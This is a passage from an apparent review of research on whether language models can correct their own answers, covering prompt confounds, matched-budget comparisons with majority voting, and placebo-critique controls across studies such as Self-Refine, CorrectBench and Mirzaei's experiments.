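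Self-Refine's CommonGen-Hard task gives the model 20 to 30 words and scores the share of them that appear in the output. The first prompt contained ten examples, each a list of words followed by a sentence, and then the new list. The model had to infer that it should use every word, and only the feedback prompt asked about missing words. In one case with 30 words, GPT-3.5 wrote a single sentence that used 16 of them.

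Madaan and colleagues reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 on this task. When Huang and colleagues ran the same prompts on a later version of GPT-3.5, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. They then wrote a new first prompt that asked for a paragraph including all of the words, and a single call with it scored 81.8. When they applied Self-Refine's revision procedure to the new outputs, for a total of seven calls, the score dropped to 75.1.

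The new prompt also left out the worked examples and asked for a paragraph instead of a sentence. Thirty words fit more easily into a paragraph, so the extra room may account for some of the improvement. The drop to 75.1 is hard to interpret too, because the revision prompts still referred to a sentence and may have encouraged the model to shorten its text. A cleaner experiment would add only the missing requirement to the original prompt and adapt the revision prompts to paragraphs. Still, a first prompt that Huang and colleagues describe as casually written beat the whole loop with a seventh as many calls.

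Kamoi and colleagues found that the first prompt in Self-Refine's dialogue task listed "not interesting" and "not very engaging" among the traits a reply should have. Under the feedback prompt, replies then lost marks for being dull. Some of GPT-4's large gain on this task presumably came from removing a fault that the model had been told to include. Kamoi and colleagues also found first prompts whose worked examples had the wrong target labels.

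### Why a fuller first prompt is a different control from resampling

Suppose an experimenter had kept the original CommonGen-Hard prompt, drawn seven sentences from it, and picked the one that used the most listed words. The prompt never clearly asked for every word, so even the best draw might fall well short. The self-correction loop would probably score higher, and the experimenter might credit its critique, even though the loop had an instruction that the draws lacked. Blind resampling tests whether a loop does better than more attempts at the same prompt, but it can't show how those attempts would have done with better instructions.

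Moving the loop's instructions into the first prompt tests whether the loop does better than those instructions would have done at the start, but it doesn't control for the number of attempts. If the loop had scored 85 against the fuller prompt's 81.8, the difference could have come from having several drafts and some way of choosing a good one. To rule out both the prompt and the extra attempts as explanations, an experimenter has to resample the fuller prompt, using as many calls as the loop does and choosing among the results in the same way.

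Which of the two controls matters more also depends on the task. On a typical mathematics benchmark, the question already contains everything the model needs, so the feedback prompt may add little that could be moved to the first prompt, and resampling is the more important check. In open-ended writing, the feedback prompt often introduces the criteria a grader will use, so even a thousand resamples from a first prompt without those criteria would be a poor comparison.

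### Rules for a fair test

In their survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues drew general rules from these problems. The rules depend on which of three questions an experiment is meant to answer.

| Question | What a fair experiment needs | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best first answers on its own? | The same model and information at both stages | No reliable evidence in general tasks, but success in a few unusually suitable ones |
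| Can it improve them with outside information? | A first answer that also uses this information as far as possible | Yes, with reliable feedback or large-scale fine-tuning |
| Is the loop's final answer better than other methods? | Strong alternatives at a similar cost | Unclear, because few papers made the comparison |

The survey's central term, "best-possible initial responses", means first answers produced with full effort, using everything that the revision stage can use, including tools, documents and training. An experiment is unfair if it revises weaker answers than these. For example, the RARR method searches the web to check an answer that the model wrote without searching. The model could have searched before answering, so an improvement doesn't show that the model can correct its best work. Checking a program by running it is fair, because there is nothing to run until the model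 has written the program.

An unfair design can still show that a loop is useful, since the final answer may beat every alternative even if the first answer was poor. Kamoi and colleagues completely reject designs that use the answer key, because nobody has the key in real use. For their first two research questions, they also exclude loops in which one model corrects another, since these don't test whether a model can improve its own answers.

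Self-correction without outside information works most clearly on tasks whose answers split into parts. If a model has to name politicians who were born in New York, it can check each name separately, and checking one birthplace is easier than producing a correct list. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does this by having the model write verification questions and answer them one at a time. This explanation for the improvement is plausible, but the survey's rules for this question require only an improvement over the first answer. Asking for several lists and keeping the names that recur might work just as well with the same number of calls.

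Some other tasks have answers that are easy to verify, such as combining four numbers to make 24. Kamoi and colleagues compare verifying these answers to having a strong external tool or even the answer key. The self-correction loop lost to a better first prompt on CommonGen-Hard, which by this standard should suit self-correction very well because finding a missing word takes no judgement. Easy verification therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage for revision.

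Kamoi and colleagues also accept that self-correction can work with reliable external feedback, such as that from a code interpreter, or with fine-tuning, which usually took more than 100,000 training examples. Fine-tuning only the revision stage would again make the comparison with the first answer unfair. They think the main obstacle in all these cases is producing good feedback, because models can generally use feedback when it is reliable.

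The same rules apply to negative results. A researcher who reports that self-correction fails should have tried strong revision prompts, but Kamoi and colleagues note that most studies, including Huang and colleagues', used simple ones. The failures reported in 2023 therefore don't show whether better prompts would have succeeded.

### A claim that models do have the ability

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that earlier failures of self-correction came from biased prompts and from choosing words at random. They kept Huang and colleagues' first prompt, set the temperature (which controls the randomness) to zero, and compared three sets of revision prompts on six benchmarks. One set asked the model to find problems with its answer, and another asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The most neutral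 set asked the model to verify that the response gave the most appropriate answer, and then to answer the original question.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asked where to find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". It switched to "tropical forest" after the "find problems" prompt but kept its answer after the neutral one. Across the benchmarks, the "find problems" prompts lowered GPT-4's score from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama 3.1's from 73.8% to 62.1%. With the neutral prompts, all four models in the main comparison improved slightly, by between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points on average.

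The experiment does well on two of the three controls. It uses a fixed sequence of three prompts and no answer key, so oracle stopping can't explain the gains. The first prompt states the task fully and already asks the model to explain its reasoning. However, Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the revision prompts and only one first prompt in this comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into both.

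The comparison does not control for budget, because the revised answers took three calls and the first answers took one, and there was no majority vote with three calls. Liu and colleagues themselves liken self-correction to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and one of their results directly supports this. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning, and revision raised this to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% without revision when the first prompt asked for its reasoning, so revision helped no more than asking for reasoning at the start.

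Some of the gains are also tiny. When the first answer included reasoning and the prompts were neutral, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, or one more right answer out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report statistically significant gains in the averages, but they give no error bars and note that GPT-4's answers vary considerably even at zero temperature. A second run of the first prompt would have shown how much the scores change without revision.

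A follow-up with the Qwen 2.5 family produced much larger gains. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, and Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. But the 3-billion-parameter model started at 85.2%, and a larger model in the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at school arithmetic. It seems more likely that many of the larger model's first answers failed for some other reason, perhaps because the grading script couldn't read them. Even the "find problems" prompt, which did so much harm elsewhere, raised its score to 86.2%.

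Temperature doesn't settle the disagreement with Huang and colleagues either, because they also ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature and found no gains. The results also conflict less than they appear to. With mild wording, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on two benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' tests and gained about half a point on the same two in Liu and colleagues' tests. Both results suggest that neutral wording mostly prevents the damage, and neither is strong evidence that the model can find its own errors.

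### CorrectBench

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported a larger positive result in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark. They compared self-correction methods on seven datasets and a range of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the models, the baseline scored 18.6%, CoVe 37.4% and Self-Refine 40.7%.

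That baseline is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing would score about 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, the models did worse than chance before revision, which suggests that the baseline prompt or the grading caused some correct answers to be missed. The 22-point gain could then come largely from getting the models to answer in the expected way.

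The methods also started from different prompts. The baseline prompt asked for little more than an answer in a particular format. For mathematics, Self-Refine began with nine worked examples and had the model solve the problem by writing a Python program. The comparison therefore combines the effects of revision, the examples and the code. Isolating the effect of revision would require comparing each method's final answers with its own first answers.

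The stopping rule is also a problem. In a sample transcript for Reflexion, the model submits a number and receives the message "Answer is CORRECT", so the loop had access to the answer key. Yet the version of Reflexion without external tools scored well below the baseline on most datasets, including 18.8 points below it on GSM8K. If that version also stopped once the key confirmed an answer, its revisions can't have changed any right answers to wrong ones, so its first attempts must have been much worse than the baseline's. That would be further evidence that the starting prompts weren't comparable.

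Tie and colleagues did measure token use, in a separate test on 150 mathematics problems. The baseline used an average of 791 tokens and scored 68.5%. A chain-of-thought prompt used 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5%, while RCI used 1,780 and scored 70.2%, which is about one more problem solved than with chain-of-thought. CoVe had a more interesting lead, scoring 75.0% with 2,019 tokens. But the test included no majority vote or blind resample, and chain-of-thought is a weak substitute for either.

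CorrectBench also reports correction and corruption rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Tie and colleagues take as evidence of effective correction with few mistakes. On HotpotQA, CoVe corrected 52.1% of wrong answers and changed 6.7% of right ones to wrong, a ratio of 7.8. Claude's baseline accuracy there was 88.3%, and at that accuracy blind redrawing would give a ratio of 7.5. On AQUA, a set of mathematics word problems, CoVe's ratio was 4.5, again only slightly above the 4.3 that redrawing would give.

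It easily clears the line on GPQA, and RARR, which can search the web, does so on all three datasets in the test. The calculation is rough because the description suggests that the answers being revised came from several models. If so, some of the revisions were one model correcting another.

The method closest to Huang and colleagues' procedure is RCI, which used the same "find problems" prompt. Its average effect ranged from a loss of 5.3 points on Python exercises to a gain of 5.9 on AQUA. The mean over the seven datasets was a loss of about 0.3, so RCI without an answer key again had an average effect close to zero on these newer models. CorrectBench shows that some packages of prompts, tools and revision beat a bare prompt, but it can't show how much the revision contributed.

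### Why revision does harm, and tests on newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied how self-correction fails on one simple task and three complex ones, using models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. On simple factual questions, self-correction made the models' intermediate and final answers waver and biased the models towards the wording of the prompt. On complex tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe errors that resemble human cognitive biases.

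One of their remedies is to repeat the question. Repetition gives the model no information about whether its answer was wrong, so if it reduces the failures, some of the harm probably came from the review prompt drawing the model away from the question. That would fit the sword and snake examples, in which GPT-3.5 gave the right answer and then changed it after a leading request. But preventing such changes is different from correcting errors. Their other remedy, fine-tuning on a few examples, changes the model itself.

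Work from 2026 has moved away from a single verdict on whether models can correct themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect may differ from task to task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* includes models that already reason at length before answering, and tests whether a further explicit revision helps them. This can show whether the revision is worthwhile for such models, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't isolate the effect of their reasoning training.

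*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares how each of six frontier models explains its own mistake with that model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanation may not match them. A convincing explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood it, even for recent models.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) is the most direct follow-up to Huang and colleagues, and adds a matched group of people who revise their own answers. On tasks with objectively right answers, the models' revisions behaved like neutral re-generation, much as GPT-3.5's changes on GSM8K had. The proposed reason is that asking a model to look again supplies no information that conflicts with its first answer. On subjective tasks, revision failed differently, by flattening the distribution of the models' responses. Separate tests of error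 detection and of revision with oracle information found that the step most responsible for the failure varied by task and by model. This complicates Kamoi and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is producing feedback, since a model that fails at revision may gain little from better feedback.

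## Experiments that give fresh sampling the same budget

If a model's revisions amount to new attempts, the tokens it uses for critiques might be better used for more attempts. Testing this requires comparing self-correction with fresh sampling that uses the same number of tokens. Self-correction methods vary widely in token use, so a single baseline, such as a vote among five answers, would be too strict for methods that use few tokens and too lenient for those that use many.

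### The sampling curve

Majority voting works with any number of answers, so its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against the number of tokens used. Collecting new answers for every point on the curve would take a lot of compute, so Mirzaei generates one pool of 16 independent answers per question and calculates the entire curve from it. For a vote among three, a program picks three of the 16 answers at random, finds the most common one, and records whether it is right and how many tokens the three used in total. It repeats this 200 times and averages over all the questions. Votes among other numbers of answers work the same way.

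Suppose the 16 answers to the gift-bag question were $24 (the correct answer) nine times, $18 five times and $12 twice. One answer picked at random is right 56% of the time. A vote among three is right about 65% of the time, with a random choice when all three differ, and a vote among all 16 is always right. On a question where most answers agree on a wrong value, extra votes lower the score. The curve averages over both kinds of question and usually rises quickly, then flattens. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.1% for one answer (297 tokens on average) to 80.9% for 16 answers (4,749 tokens).

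The next step is to find a method's average token use on this curve. Self-Refine used 1,436 tokens per question with the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, which is between the totals for four and six fresh answers. Linear interpolation between those two points gives voting a score of 88.1%, compared with 83.3% for Self-Refine. The true curve lies above the straight line, so this estimate slightly understates voting's score and favors Self-Refine. The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain, because there is only one way to draw 16 answers from a pool of 16.

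Voting doesn't work well for code because two correct programs seldom match word for word. Researchers instead use a test suite to measure how often at least one of k fresh programs passes, called pass@k. One pool of programs is enough to estimate this too. If 3 of 50 programs pass, the chance that a random ten of them include a passing one is 1 − C(47,10)/C(50,10), or about 50%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

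### Calls, tokens and delay

Calls to the model are easy to count, but they differ in length. Self-Refine's seven calls produced those 1,436 tokens, while seven fresh answers would have taken about 2,100, because critiques tend to be shorter than solutions. Matching the number of calls would have given voting almost 50% more tokens than Self-Refine.

Output tokens are a fairer measure of writing, but they leave out what the model reads. A loop keeps sending the model its earlier answers and critiques, whereas a fresh attempt needs only the question. Mirzaei counts only output tokens in the main results, which favours the loops, and then recalculates one method, Best-of-8, with input included. In Best-of-8, the model writes eight answers, reads them all and picks one. Counting input increased its largest deficit against voting from 14.1 to 16.8 percentage points.

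Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, prefer total tokens, which reflect both computation and delay reasonably well. For prices they use the formula

cost = α₁ × input tokens + α₂ × output tokens,

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's two rates. If one request asks for several answers to the same question, the input counts only once, which makes fresh sampling cheaper still.

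Measuring time instead of tokens can reverse the ranking of a self-correction loop and fresh sampling, because fresh answers can be generated at the same time, while each round of a loop has to wait for the one before. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, tested a loop with Qwen3-32B on competition problems. The loop used 95% fewer tokens than a vote among 20 answers but took 10.1 hours, while the vote took 7.3.

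Output tokens seem a sensible way to measure the budget when testing whether a critique caused the improvement, because they are the measure most favorable to the self-correction loop. A loop that loses to fresh sampling on output tokens would usually lose by more on other measures.

### Two early comparisons

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether repairing programs works better than writing more of them. They had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write Python programs, explain why the failing ones had failed, and repair them. They compared each run with the same number of fresh programs. Both arms used tests to decide success and a temperature of 0.8, so the comparison has fewer confounds than some later ones.

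On APPS, a set of fairly hard programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did only 0.97 times as well. Repair worked best when it started from many different programs. It was hard to predict which tasks would favor repair over fresh sampling, because repairs and fresh programs succeed most often on the same tasks. Counting programs leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations, but a second analysis that counted tokens showed the same overall trends.

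Olausson and colleagues also kept the number of repairs fixed and changed only the feedback. For 40 failed programs, GPT-4 tried 25 repairs per piece of feedback. About 33% of the repairs passed when GPT-4 had written the feedback, compared with 53% when human programmers had. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, as were 7 of the 80 human ones. The content of a critique can matter a great deal. Testing whether GPT-4's own explanations were better than none requires a placebo arm, which later code-repair trials added.

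Wang and colleagues gave a range of methods the same cap of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually matched or beat the rest. In a six-agent debate, the first six answers are produced independently, just as in a vote, and the debate's accuracy curve flattened once the agents began to read one another's work. The answers also became less varied with each round, which limited how much a later vote could help.

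The main exception was Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through partial solutions and evaluates them along the way. On the puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 scored far higher with this method than it could with voting at any budget. GPT-3.5 did much worse with it than with voting. Kamoi and colleagues single out this puzzle as easy to verify, so the GPT-4 result may not carry over to other tasks.

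Mirzaei notes that the study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no error bars. With that few questions, the 95% interval around a difference would extend about 3 to 8 points in each direction, which is more than many of the differences in question.

### Seven methods, each at its own cost

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with proper statistics, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The seven methods were a single step-by-step answer, Plan-and-Solve, best-of-8, Self-Refine with three rounds, debate among three agents, and two versions of Reflexion. The first two involve no self-correction, though Plan-and-Solve asks the model for a plan before it answers. In the published version of Reflexion, the model decides whether to retry, while the forced version always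 runs three rounds. The 7B model ran only four of the methods, so there are 36 comparisons.

The table shows each method's accuracy minus the accuracy of voting with the same budget, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are still significant after correcting for testing several methods in one setting.

| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH |
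|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

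No method was reliably better than voting. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. Under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only Best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remain significantly worse. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than the individual results, because Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-8 came out below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Those 18 share questions and sampling pools, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent results would, but a pattern this consistent is still unlikely to be due to chance.

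In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer. With the 7B model on MATH-500, both scored 66.7%, although Self-Refine generated nearly five times as much text. Correcting and spoiling equal numbers of answers could produce a tie, but this is unlikely to happen five times, so the models probably changed very few answers. Huang and colleagues saw a different failure on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers. Here the critiques seem to have done little harm, but they used tokens that would have brought voting to 73.0%.

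Voting ran at a temperature of 0.7 because it needs varied answers, while Self-Refine and Reflexion ran at zero. A single answer at zero temperature did about as well as one at 0.7 in most settings, and 5.7 points better with the 3B model on MATH-500, so the lower temperature didn't directly reduce the loops' accuracy. But it may have made the models more likely to repeat their first answers, so a loop running at 0.7 would have been a useful addition.

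The limit on answer length is a bigger problem. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, and some of the longer MATH-500 solutions were cut off before they reached an answer. A single unfinished answer counts as wrong, but a vote can still be right when several of its answers are unfinished. When the 7B model's results are limited to the 109 questions that every method finished, Best-of-8 goes from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it, a statistically significant lead. Self-Refine's deficit shrinks from 6.3 to 4.5 points and is no longer significant. These 109 questions are easier than average, so neither the full set nor the subset clearly gives the right comparison. Every GSM8K answer was readable, so those results don't have this problem, and the three self-inspecting methods lost to voting there too.

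With 150 questions, the experiment can reliably detect differences of about five or six points, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from self-correction. The error bars also reflect only the variation from the choice of questions, and running the same questions again might have shifted the results further.

Mathematics is also a special case because sampled answers can be counted and the most common one chosen. Self-Refine was mainly a method for open-ended writing, where a draft can be a little better or worse in many ways and there is no most common answer. Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may work better there, since majority voting, its strongest competitor, isn't available.

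### Judging against counting

One comparison in the experiment avoids nearly all of these problems. In best-of-8, the model chooses among eight answers it has already written, and Mirzaei also took the most common answer among the same eight. The text and temperature are the same for both methods, so they differ only in how the final answer is chosen.

The last two columns of the table count discordant pairs, the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Only these questions contribute to the difference between the methods. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

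| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Counting | Difference | Only the model right | Only the count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 2 | 4 |

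The smaller models were very poor at judging answers. The 1.5B model picked whichever answer came first about three-quarters of the time, and its score of 71.3% on GSM8K was close to the 70.1% for a single sampled answer. The 3B model did even worse on MATH-500, where it scored below the 55.7% that it would have averaged by choosing at random.

At 7B the penalty had almost disappeared, mainly because the model agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K it disagreed on 8 of 150 questions, down from 30 for the smallest model. When the two disagreed and one was right, it was still usually the majority. With only 11 discordant pairs at this size, the 7B result is weak evidence about whether the model was becoming a better judge.

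The test is relevant to self-correction because a model that revises its own answer also has to recognise which version is right. It tests that ability only partly, since the model just chose an answer and wrote no critique. Longer instructions or a separate score for each answer might have helped. Mirzaei also cites work in which a model trained to verify answers did beat voting at about 7B parameters, which suggests that an untrained model's judgement limits Best-of-8.

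### A loop that never ran

The published form of Reflexion scored 74.0% on GSM8K with the smallest model, 3.9 points above voting. As the first section mentioned, Reflexion never retried with this model, so this is the score of a single answer plus a short and useless check. When Mirzaei forced the loop to run, the score was 71.3%, 5.0 points below voting with the same larger budget.

With the 3B model, the same code stopped at once on 77% of the GSM8K questions but on only 31% of the MATH-500 questions. It was in effect a very different procedure on each benchmark, and accuracy alone would not have shown this. Any test of a method whose own rules determine when it acts should therefore report how often it acted.

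Reflexion never retried with the 1.5B model, so its answers should have matched those of the plain single-answer method, which ran at the same temperature. The two still differed by three correct answers on GSM8K and by two, in the other direction, on MATH-500, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Xu and colleagues traced similar differences to the way servers batch requests. Whatever the cause here, a lead of a couple of points can arise without any reflection.

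### Results that favour refinement

Three papers from 2026 report more encouraging results. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur has models repair programs after seeing error messages. *Refining Over Resampling* revises each of eight answers before taking a vote. Jin and colleagues use a small trained network to decide when a model should stop revising. None of the three papers gives equal computation to the methods it compares.

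| Paper | Computation | Temperature | What chose the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur | Up to five attempts in each arm, with unequal tokens | 0 for repair, 0.8 for fresh programs | The benchmark's tests in both arms |
| *Refining Over Resampling* | Eight answers in each arm, with far more computation for refinement | 0.7 in both | A majority vote in both |
| Jin and colleagues | Fewer tokens for the loop | 0.7 in both | The controller for the loop, a majority vote for fresh answers |

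On the 164 HumanEval coding problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with up to four code repairs and 90.9% with five fresh programs. Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% with repair and 86.0% with fresh programs. Qwen3-32B solved 92.7% either way, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh programs. Arimbur concludes that repair becomes the better strategy as models become more capable.

The two leads are four and six problems. In another part of the study, the 70B model's first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% over three runs with the same prompt and zero temperature. Scout's score varied by a similar amount, so leads of this size could come from differences between sessions.

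Repair also used fewer tokens with the 70B model (112,000 against 231,000 for fresh sampling), but it stopped as soon as a program passed, while the count for fresh sampling seems to include all five programs for every problem. Generating one fresh program for every problem takes about 46,000 tokens in total. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first pass, only about 17% of the problems would have needed more than one program. Even if each of those had used all five, the total would be about 78,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used, provided that the harder problems don't need much longer programs.

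A more elaborate repair prompt, with instructions to reason step by step about the error, brought the 70B model to 96.3% after only two repairs, well above the score for five fresh programs. However, the instructions for the first attempt required the model to return only code, without explanations, so the repair step allowed reasoning that the fresh attempts did not. This difference is similar to the missing requirement in Self-Refine's word-list task. A fairer comparison would let the fresh attempts reason too. Even then, a higher score for repair would reflect the combined effect of the error message and the model's reasoning about it.

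*Refining Over Resampling* refines eight answers to each question before taking a vote. Each answer goes through four rounds in which the model continues its reasoning, criticises it and corrects it. This takes 13 calls per answer, or 104 per question, while the plain vote takes eight. The paper states that this is not an equal-budget comparison. It estimates the operations in each call as twice the number of model parameters times the total number of tokens. If eight answers take eight times as much computation as one, the paper's figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as the plain vote for one 7B mathematics model and about 34 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

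The largest gain came from that smaller model on MATH500, where the vote scored 29.4% and refinement 58.0%. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, since accuracy levels off as votes are added. But most of the gain didn't depend on the critique, because the score without the critique step was already 55.6%. The remaining 2.4 points may also come from the step's extra tokens rather than from the critique itself.

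The starting score is also suspiciously low. A single answer scored 26.2% here, whereas in Mirzaei's experiment the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 47.3% with a single answer on a sample of the same benchmark. If the model here was the version without instruction tuning, the extra rounds may mostly have helped it finish its answers in a readable form.

The critique in the paper's own example of a successful correction is hardly better than the gift-bag critique. The correct answer was an angle of 28°, which the model had already found before the critique. The critique included an objection that the solution ignored a right angle at A, but the problem has no such angle. It also included a suggested equation that would make the angle negative. The model didn't use the equation, worked through the problem again and still got 28°. The new derivation was sounder than the old one,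 but it can hardly have come from the critique.

**Stopping by confidence.** The results from Jin and colleagues are harder to attribute to a larger budget, because their loop used fewer tokens than the vote. After the model answers, a controller checks how confident the model was in each stretch of its text. It then accepts the answer, prompts the model to review it, or prompts it to try a different approach. The model made about 2.7 attempts per problem on average.

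The most striking figure, a 190-fold saving, comes from a comparison with a vote among 512 answers. That baseline is wasteful, because with the model DeepSeek-8B, a vote among 20 scored higher on three of the four contests. Compared with the vote among 20, the loop scored higher on five of the 12 combinations of model and contest, lower on five and the same on two. It used at least 32% fewer tokens on all 12. Its best result was on problems from the Harvard-MIT tournament, where DeepSeek-8B scored 81.3% with the loop and 72.6% with the vote, with the loop using 58% fewer tokens.

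This is good evidence that the loop is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions. The controller learned from attempts labelled with the answer key, on problems from the same four contests. The scores seem to cover all 30 problems in each contest, including those that supplied the training attempts. Fresh sampling would also use fewer tokens if it stopped early when the model was confident. The paper's main comparisons don't include a controller that requests a fresh attempt instead of a revision.

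One baseline comes close to that missing version. It draws 20 fresh answers, filters them by confidence, and takes a vote among the rest. On the same tournament problems it scored 82.0%, slightly above the loop, but used about twice as many tokens. So the loop's gain in accuracy may well come from the confidence signal, and its lower token use from the decision to stop.

### Larger models

The comparisons with fresh sampling above used OpenAI models from 2023 and various open models, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) tested models closer to current commercial systems. It ran Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 through ten rounds of refinement on 50 programming tasks and scored the efficiency of the resulting code. All three improved, mostly within the first three or four rounds, while token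 use and price kept rising roughly linearly.

These trends help someone decide when to stop running more rounds. They are weak evidence that the critique helps, because keeping the best of several fresh programs would also bring large early gains and smaller later ones. To separate the critique's effect from that of resampling, an experiment needs to compare each round's score with the score from fresh programs generated on the same budget, using the same rule to pick the best.

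Judging could beat majority voting in stronger models if their judgement is better. Mirzaei suggests tracking how often a model is right when it overrules the majority of its own answers, counting only cases where either its choice or the majority answer is correct. Judging beats majority voting only if this rate is above one half. The highest rate in the experiment was one in three, for the 7B model on MATH-500, and it was based on only six questions. Measuring the rate in a leading model would take eight answers and one extra call per question, on questions hard enough for the answers to disagree.

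## Experiments that replace the critique with a placebo

Comparing a self-correction loop with fresh sampling on the same budget shows whether the loop is worth running, but not what the critique contributed. The loop can do worse than fresh sampling even when its critiques contain useful information, because the model also rereads its failed attempt, which may make its next answer worse. An experimenter can separate the two effects by returning the failed attempt with a message that looks like a critique but has no usable content.

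### Attention controls and empty critiques

A trial of a breathing class has no equivalent of a drug trial's sugar pill, because patients know whether they are doing breathing exercises. It needs a control class that offers the same company and attention without the exercises. The difference between the two classes estimates the effect of the exercises, and the difference between the control class and no class estimates the effect of company and attention. But if the control patients spend the hour talking about their health and some take up walking as a result, the trial will understate the effect of the exercises.

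Placebo feedback applies the same idea to a model. On the gift-bag question, a real critique would be that GPT-3.5 subtracted the no-shows twice. A placebo might be that the answer is wrong and each step should follow from the one before. Both messages take one turn and have the same format and roughly the same length, but the placebo would fit any wrong answer. Some training studies instead use a reflection on a different question as the placebo.

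With four arms (a single attempt, blind resampling, placebo feedback and real feedback), the apparent gain from feedback splits into three parts:

real − single = (resampling − single) + (placebo − resampling) + (real − placebo).

The difference in performance between resampling and a single attempt measures the effect of the extra attempts. The difference between placebo feedback and resampling measures the effect of the model seeing its own attempt and being told that it failed. The difference between real and placebo feedback measures the effect of the feedback's content. Comparing a self-correction loop with a single attempt gives only the sum of these three effects.

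Leaving out the critique is a looser control than replacing it with a placebo. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compares revision after a critique from a very small model with revision after no critique. This separates the effect of the critique from that of the extra pass, but the prompt without a critique is also shorter, so the presence of additional text could still explain a difference.

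### Telling GPT-4 only that it was wrong

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an early version of this experiment on graph colouring. The task is to colour every point in a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 attempted 100 random networks of 10 to 17 points, with up to 15 rounds of feedback on each. In some arms, a program checked the colouring and determined when to stop. Such a program needs no answer key because it only compares the colours at the two ends of each connection.

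| What GPT-4 received | What ended the loop | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt) | | 16% |
| Its own critique | GPT-4's judgement | 1% |
| Its own critique | The checking program | 40% |
| Only that the colouring was wrong | The checking program | about 40% |
| One real error | The checking program | about 40% |
| All the real errors | The checking program | about 40% |
| Nothing (15 independent draws) | The checking program | 40% |

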